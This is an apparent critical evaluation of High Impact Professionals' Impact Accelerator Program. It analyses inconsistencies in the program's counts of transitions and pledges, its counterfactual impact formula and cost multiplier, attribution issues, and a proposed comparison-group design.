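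HIP also varies which rounds it includes in its totals. On 20 May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues wrote that HIP had run eight rounds, but that month's totals still covered seven. The August totals included round nine almost immediately. This choice of rounds accounts for part of the drop from 22% to 17%.

The number of known transitions among people who joined in 2024 grew over time. In November 2024, High Impact Professionals (2024) knew of at least 20 transitions that year through the IAP and the Talent Directory together. High Impact Professionals put the number at almost 40 by July 2025, and at 43 of about 130 IAP participants, or 33%, by September. Subtracting those 43 and the five from the 2023 pilot from the September total of 55 leaves seven transitions among the 141 people in the first two rounds of 2025, or 5%, but the second round had ended less than two months earlier.

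Time doesn't seem to explain the whole fall, though. By August 2026 the three 2025 rounds were about as old as the 2024 rounds had been in September 2025, so the two years can be compared. Subtracting the same 48 older transitions from 97 leaves at most 49 for the 216 people who took part in 2025, or 23%, compared with 33% for the year before. The gap would be smaller if HIP had since removed some of the older transitions, but it would have had to remove about 20 to close it. Either a smaller share of people in the larger 2025 rounds changed careers, or HIP lost touch with more of them. HIP's plans for 2026 include better follow-up with past participants, which suggests that lost contact explains some of the gap.

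### Concrete actions and pledges

Adding the 215 people taking concrete actions to the 97 transitions gives 312 of 569 participants, or 55%. HIP gives skilled volunteering as an example of a concrete action but doesn't say how much is enough or how recent it must be. Between February and May 2026, the number of people taking concrete actions fell from 167 to 160 among the same 359 participants, while transitions rose by three. At least four people therefore dropped out of both groups, presumably because they had stopped taking such actions.

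High Impact Professionals reported in August 2026 that 80 participants had taken a giving pledge during a round, 24 of them the 10% Pledge and 56 the Trial Pledge. The number has grown quickly since late 2024, when High Impact Professionals (2024) knew of 15 participants giving a meaningful share of their salary, including five with a 10% Pledge. In spring 2025, it reported 18 pledges from the first four rounds and eight from the round that had just ended.

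The pledge totals don't always agree with each other:

- In September 2025, High Impact Professionals gave a total of 44 but broke it down into 15 and 32, which makes 47. A memo from the same month has 46.
- In May 2026, High Impact Professionals gave 70 in one notice, while another notice had 78, made up of 21 and 57.
- The August 2026 total has one Trial Pledge fewer than the higher May count. Someone may have moved up to the 10% Pledge.

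The participant counts differ in similar ways. For 2024, High Impact Professionals reported 122 participants in its annual summary and about 130 elsewhere, while the running totals imply 124. In February 2026, it said 359 people had "completed" the program, but in May it used the same number for participants. This makes little difference because so few people drop out. The errors are small, and none would change a reader's view of the program, but the totals are best quoted as approximate.

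HIP's combined totals for all its programs are a bigger source of confusion. Giving What We Can repeats HIP's figures of 88 transitions and 91 pledges as of 2025. In autumn 2026, HIP advertised "140+ career changes", at least 43 more than the IAP's August total of 97. Directory hires probably make up much of the difference, though HIP knew of only 22 a year earlier and the notice gives no breakdown. The IAP total is the more relevant figure for someone deciding whether to apply to that program.

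### How HIP follows people up

High Impact Professionals (HIP) collects updates from participants during the program and at the follow-up meetings. After the six-month survey, it sends them reminders every six months. It keeps a record for each participant of the steps they have taken and their estimated impact. Pledges are easier to check than jobs because HIP can see them on a dashboard that Giving What We Can provides to its partners.

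HIP gives no response rates in its account of this system or in its short summaries of 2024 and 2025. Missing answers could bias the results in either direction. HIP divides the transitions it knows about by all participants, so a person who changes jobs and never replies makes the share too low. But a person who takes a high-impact job, leaves after four months and stops replying may still be counted as a transition. The response rates at six and twelve months would show how serious either problem could be, and how many of the 257 people with no reported transition or action had told HIP they were doing nothing and how many had not replied.

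### The impact formula

HIP turns each career change into a sum of money. It estimates what the role is worth in a year, reduces that twice to allow for what would have happened anyway, and adds up the result over a limited period:

impact = yearly value of the role × individual adjustment × program adjustment × years (at most 2.5)

If a contract is shorter than two and a half years, HIP uses its actual length. HIP calls the two adjustments the "individual counterfactual" and the "program counterfactual" but doesn't define them in its memo. The first probably accounts for the person who would otherwise have taken the job, and the second for the chance that the participant would have made the move without the IAP.

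Suppose a charity hires a former participant as head of operations, and HIP values the role at $100,000 a year. HIP estimates that the charity would have lost 40% of that value by hiring its second choice, and that there was a 45% chance the participant would not have made the move without the program. Over 2.5 years, the result is $100,000 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 2.5, or $45,000. If the 45% chance were instead 15%, the result would be $15,000. At the original 45%, a six-month contract would be worth $9,000.

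Because the inputs are multiplied together, small overestimates compound. Someone who sets the value of the role and both percentages a quarter too high will get almost double the right answer.

### Checking the 2025 headline

For 2025, High Impact Professionals (HIP) reported more than 50 career transitions, about 70 new pledges and $2.5 million in counterfactual impact, which it described as 16.2 times its costs. The last two figures imply that HIP spent about $154,000. That is plausible, since its budget options for the year started at $136,000 for the existing team and rose to $191,000 with a program director for half the year.

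The total is less than $50,000 per transition, even with pledges included. HIP values pledges using Giving What We Can's figures for partner organizations. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, advises partners to credit themselves with $10,000 for each 10% Pledge and $1,000 for each Trial Pledge. At those rates, HIP's 18 lifetime pledges and roughly 52 Trial Pledges were worth about $232,000, or 9% of the total, close to HIP's own estimate that pledges make up about a tenth of its impact. Subtracting the pledges leaves at most about $45,000 per transition, or $18,000 for each of the two and a half years.

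The average value per transition has hardly changed since 2024. HIP claimed over $1 million that November, when it knew of at least 20 transitions, and over $1.8 million for the full year, with 36. Both work out at around $50,000 per transition, including pledges. The total therefore grew almost entirely because HIP counted more transitions, which is not new evidence for the value it puts on each one.

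A donor could reasonably doubt those values, and the 16.2 figure, and still believe that HIP covers its costs. If the career changes were worth only a tenth of HIP's estimate, they and the pledges would still total about $459,000, three times what HIP spent.

The pledge figures are uncertain too. Whitfield estimates that the average person who takes the 10% Pledge gives $100,000 before retiring, and attributes $15,000 of that to Giving What We Can's work after discounting for delay, less effective charities and money people would have given anyway. Whitfield credits two-thirds of the $15,000 to whoever brought about the pledge and the rest to supporting the donor afterwards, but calls this split subjective. Only about 30% of these pledgers still record donations on Giving What We Can's platform after five years.

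Whitfield also gives a more cautious estimate, which values a 10% Pledge at about $6,000 and a Trial Pledge at $700. At these values, and with the same split between getting and supporting pledges, HIP's 2025 pledges would be worth under $90,000, less than HIP spent that year. HIP says its pledges alone are projected to move more money than its annual operating costs, but this is true only on the more optimistic estimate.

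Giving What We Can reports a multiplier of about 7 for 2025 in *Understanding and improving our impact is core to our work*. HIP's is more than twice as high, but the two measure different things. Giving What We Can estimates donations and has records of many of them, while about nine-tenths of HIP's total depends on what HIP thinks a job is worth. For 2023 and 2024, Giving What We Can also published a pessimistic multiplier of 0.9 alongside its best guess of 6, whereas HIP's summary gives only one number.

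HIP's multiplier also seems to leave out unpaid time. The implied $154,000 is roughly the cost of running the organization, which leaves little room for the time of the volunteers who lead the cohorts. Participants give much more time than the volunteers do. At 21 to 27 hours each, the 216 people who took part in 2025 spent about 4,500 to 5,800 hours on the course, which at $50 an hour would be worth more than HIP's whole budget. Many of them presumably gave up leisure rather than useful work, so counting all of that time as a cost would be too harsh. But paying facilitators would lower the multiplier for an organization that copied the program.

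### What counts as high-impact

HIP both decides which roles count as high-impact and estimates their value, so Neel Nanda's unanswered question about the definition is important. A board seat, a contract and a full-time job can each count as one transition, and readers can't tell how many of the 97 transitions are of each kind.

80,000 Hours, an older career-advice nonprofit that also grew out of effective altruism, was more open about this. It counted a "significant plan change" when someone's plans had shifted by 20% and the shift was plausibly due to its help. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) reports 107 such changes by December 2013, more than 60 of them found through a survey, and includes 27 case studies. This standard was looser than HIP's, since a person can change plans without changing jobs, but readers could dispute the definition and the cases. HIP could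 similarly publish an anonymous list of roles, with the value and the two adjustments it used for each.

### Who gets the credit

No independent evaluation of HIP's results appears to be public. The closest is *How Three Grantees Are Helping People Find High-Impact Careers* (2026) by Coefficient Giving, one of HIP's funders. Coefficient Giving says career programs can be harder to evaluate than its other grants because they help people indirectly and a career change can take years to show its effects. It still thinks these programs may be among its best grants, and it describes two IAP participants.

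Simon Ling was a pediatric gastroenterologist who wanted to do more in global health. A staff member at 80,000 Hours suggested the IAP to him. He called the program "a game changer" because he had previously thought mainly of large, well-known organizations. Afterwards he had occasional calls with HIP and volunteered for a smaller organization, Clear Solutions. Both helped him apply to lead High Impact Medicine, which advises doctors on their careers, and he started there in June 2025. The IAP plausibly made a difference, and 80,000 Hours and Clear Solutions could also fairly claim part of the credit. If they and HIP each counted the whole move, the same career change would be counted three times.

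The other participant, Ameer Virani, had worked in responsible tourism for a decade. He joined the IAP in summer 2024 and then got into Charity Entrepreneurship, where he met his co-founder and received seed funding. They started Scale Welfare, which works on farmed fish welfare in Southeast Asia. In March 2026 it was still looking for an intervention and hoped to pilot its first one later that year. Any estimate of his new role's value in the first year or so would have been a guess, since the charity had not yet tested anything.

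Both men were already looking for a change when they joined, which is the main difficulty with crediting the program. HIP selects capable people who want to move, some of whom would have moved anyway. A reader called the early one-in-three success rate "amazingly high" in a comment on High Impact Professionals' *Fall 2024 Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals* (2024). HIP attributed the rate to features of the program, including a network of people who push each other and the wide range of careers it covers, but HIP's selection process could also explain much of it.

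HIP takes some care not to overclaim. It counts nothing after two and a half years, which probably understates the value of people who stay longer or found a lasting charity. It gives volunteering only a token value. In its 2025 review, it removed a few transitions that had not happened and adopted Giving What We Can's updated figures for pledges. It has also called measuring career changes "a hard problem" and asked other organizations how they do it. These habits are good but don't help much with the program adjustment, which requires estimating what participants would have done without the IAP.

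HIP has no comparison group to provide that estimate, but it could create one with fairly little effort. It already marks applicants' test tasks, so it could follow those who were narrowly accepted and those who were narrowly rejected. Suppose that after a year 25% of the first group and 15% of the second had moved into high-impact roles. The program would then have caused about 10 of every 25 transitions in the first group, and HIP could use 40% in its formula instead of a guess. Rejected applicants would be less likely to answer a survey, so staff would have to look up some of them on LinkedIn. Staff would also need to judge the roles without knowing which group each person was in.
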